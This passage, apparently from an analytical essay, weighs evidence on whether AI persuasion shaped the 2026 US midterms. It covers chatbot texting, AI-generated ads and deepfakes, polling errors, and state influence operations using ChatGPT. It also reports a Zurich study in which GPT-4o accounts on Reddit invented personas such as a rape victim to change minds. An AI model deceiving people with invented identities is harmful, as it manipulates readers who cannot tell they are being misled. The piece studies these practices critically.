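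The low rates may also have more to do with text messages than with AI. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which ordinary political texts raised turnout only slightly. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that texting worked until campaigns overused it. A chatbot that voters reach another way might hold their attention better.

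Few campaigns seem to have tried AI texting. Convos, the company that helped build the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number. The total number of campaigns using these tools is hard to estimate because campaigns often don't disclose that they use them.

### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 cycle. By early September 2026, researchers had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, on which campaigns had spent at least $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The total reached $137 million by October 21 (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). It later rose to $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024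 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 percent of the ads (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

Republicans then lost badly. AllSides' *What the Polls Missed about the Midterms* (2026) lists eight Senate seats that Democrats took from them, including the one in Texas. Javaid notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that James Talarico, who won there, was among the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

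Talarico's victory doesn't show that the deepfakes had no effect. They may have slightly reduced his margin, or they may have backfired. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which voters trusted real and fake videos significantly less when researchers added AI disclaimers. But Rogelberg reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no label, so a backlash would have required many viewers to spot the AI themselves.

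We also learn little about chatbots from the ads. AI may have produced the pictures and voices, but a viewer couldn't raise an objection and get an answer. Many campaigns would probably have filmed much the same ad without AI.

Even $187 million for AI-generated ads is a small part of campaign spending. The 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, according to *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025). If the 2026 cycle cost half as much, AI-generated ads made up about 2.5 percent of the total.

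### Tadepalli's argument from the polls

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, we should be able to see the results by now, because any campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology. If AI messages were changing minds during the midterms, voters should have swung late towards the side that sent most of them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, so they should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

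Morris (2026) found a similar figure in a fuller comparison, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Democrats beat their polling averages from the last three weeks by 3.5 points on average. But that is not much larger than the typical polling miss since 1998, which is about 2.8 points in either direction.

Morris attributes most of the 2026 polling error to the models pollsters use to predict who will vote. In September and October, people who told Morris's own pollsters that they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Their 2024 votes were also similar to those of the people who actually voted in 2026. The pollsters seem to have reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote, although Morris accepts that the samples may still have missed some kinds of voters.

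This matters for Tadepalli's argument because the direction of the apparent swing depends on which poll figure we use. The vote moved towards Democrats compared with the published averages, but about a point towards Republicans compared with the figure for people who said they would definitely vote. Tadepalli would expect a swing towards Republicans if the AI ads had worked. However, a difference that small is probably noise, and any effect of AI that we could hope to find this way would be just as hard to distinguish from noise.

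The timing of the ads is also a problem for comparing polls with the result. About 43 percent of the known spending on AI ads had occurred by early September, and 73 percent by October 21. If the earlier ads changed anyone's mind, polls in the last three weeks would already have included much of the change, so a gap between those polls and the result can reveal only what happened after the interviews. Late ads do matter most, since the effects of advertising fade quickly, but the comparison still leaves out most of the spending.

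A harder problem is that any effect may be too small to detect. If late AI messages had gained Republicans 0.3 points, Democrats would have beaten their polls by 3.5 points instead of 3.8, and nobody could have told the difference. If polls miss by about 2.8 points in a random direction each election year, researchers would need hundreds of election years to detect a steady effect of 0.3 points. Adding more races from the same year wouldn't help much, because polls tend to miss in the same direction nearly everywhere.

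Comparing states with many AI ads to states with few wouldn't solve this either. Campaigns spend most where they expect a close race. Some of the most closely watched races also had the largest polling misses in 2026, at almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. Whatever drove turnout in those states could easily hide an effect of the ads or be mistaken for one.

Election results are weak evidence of whether a campaign's tools worked. In the Wisconsin election, Taylor, the candidate the chatbot supported, won by a wide margin. About 10,000 people replied to the chatbot, so it almost certainly didn't decide the outcome. Taylor's victory is therefore poor evidence that AI persuasion works, and the Republican defeat in November is no better as evidence that it fails.

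The midterms make very large effects implausible. If AI messages had moved the margin by 10 points towards Republicans after the last polls, then without those messages the polls would have missed by more than 13 points. The low response to text chatbots is Tadepalli's stronger evidence, because it comes from counting what voters did and doesn't depend on explaining an election result.

Random assignment can reveal effects that we can't see in election results. Simon and Altay describe an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable US voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. With a comparison group of about 300,000 other voters, the margin of error for turnout would be about 0.2 percentage points. The ads caused differences in turnout between groups of voters that were small but distinguishable from zero. We would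 learn much more about AI persuasion from a similar trial of a campaign chatbot than from another election.

### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments and others who run fake accounts have a strong motive to use AI and don't have to worry about campaign regulators. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli recounts that the first report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation's content spreads. None had drawn much engagement from real audiences. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

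This is good evidence that making text easy to produce isn't enough to attract an audience, but weak evidence about persuasion, because we can't learn how posts affect readers from an operation that nobody reads. The models in the first report are also old now, though better writing alone wouldn't have attracted followers to those accounts.

OpenAI can report only the operations it catches among its own users. A careful operator could run an open model on private computers, where no AI company can monitor its use, and might also be better at hiding its accounts. The reports could therefore overrepresent clumsy operations. Investigators who study social media can find some of the operations that OpenAI misses, but they are more likely to notice accounts that repeat themselves or post at odd hours.

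Tadepalli also appeals to readers' own experience. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that such accounts changed anyone's mind. This may well be right, but it is hard to judge from experience, because people remember the fake accounts they recognised, and a successful one would have looked like an ordinary person with a good point.

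In one case, AI persuaded people outside a survey. Researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile for changing minds, compared with real users. In an OpenAI test where paid raters judged similar arguments by the same model, the model ranked only around the 78th percentile.

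The Reddit accounts invented personal histories, including one as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. Linch considers the deception a reason to take the result more seriously, because most experiments don't allow lying, and anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will probably lie. But the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to humans or AI, and the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI already had the attention that the influence operations and text campaigns failed to get.

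### Why researchers disagree about what comes next

Many political scientists expect the effects to stay small. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez predict that most people will still see little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They expect AI to matter more by making propaganda and monitoring cheaper for groups with few resources. They also warn that governments that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the models.

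Simon agrees that attention is scarce, and thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder. Simon and Altay add that people form party loyalties early and tend to trust their own beliefs over what others tell them. Repetition doesn't always overcome this. In one study they cite, repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

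Most of this evidence comes from advertising and news, where a message has to compete for attention, so it applies well to a campaign that texts strangers but less well to an assistant people already consult every day. Tadepalli's argument also leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends. Records of campaign spending would not show the influence of either the assistant or the recommendations.

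A campaign could test these expectations by randomly assigning the voters on its list to a chatbot, a human texter or no contact, and later surveying all of them, including those who never replied. If the chatbot made almost no difference across the whole list, even as the models improved, this would support Simon and Nyhan and colleagues. A lasting difference across the list, or a rise in response rates from 1 or 2 percent to 20, would count against them. The trial could also show whether Tadepalli is right that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. If voters who replied were persuaded much less than participants in experiments are, getting voters' attention wouldn't be the only obstacle to persuading them.

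Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly to include winning attention, building relationships, shaping what people want and deceiving them, as well as winning arguments. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in this sense, where a professional might be a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The experiments suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Linch is only moderately confident, and thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

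A low reply rate counts against AI on this definition, since getting a reply is part of the job. But AI may have had less impact partly because few people have tried to use it this way, which wouldn't show that it lacks skill. A fairer test would give AI and professional fundraisers similar lists of strangers and compare the money raised per name, including the people who never replied. If AI raised more per name, Linch's estimate would look too low. If it raised more per conversation but less per name, Linch would be right that its skill in debate doesn't extend to the whole job. Even then, a charity might prefer the AI, because it could contact a hundred times as many people.

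Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned about who has access to the most persuasive systems. They think an average effect near zero could hide large gains in the few contests where only one side had such a system. The midterms were a poor test of this because, although Republicans seem to have experimented more with AI, liberal groups used it too, and much of the technology came from firms that any campaign could hire.

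The best evidence for their concern would be a chatbot that won votes when only one side had it and stopped doing so once the other side got an equally good one. To test this, researchers would first need to know which campaigns use chatbots. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant, so researchers there could ask volunteers to forward their campaign texts and count how many from each side include the disclosure.
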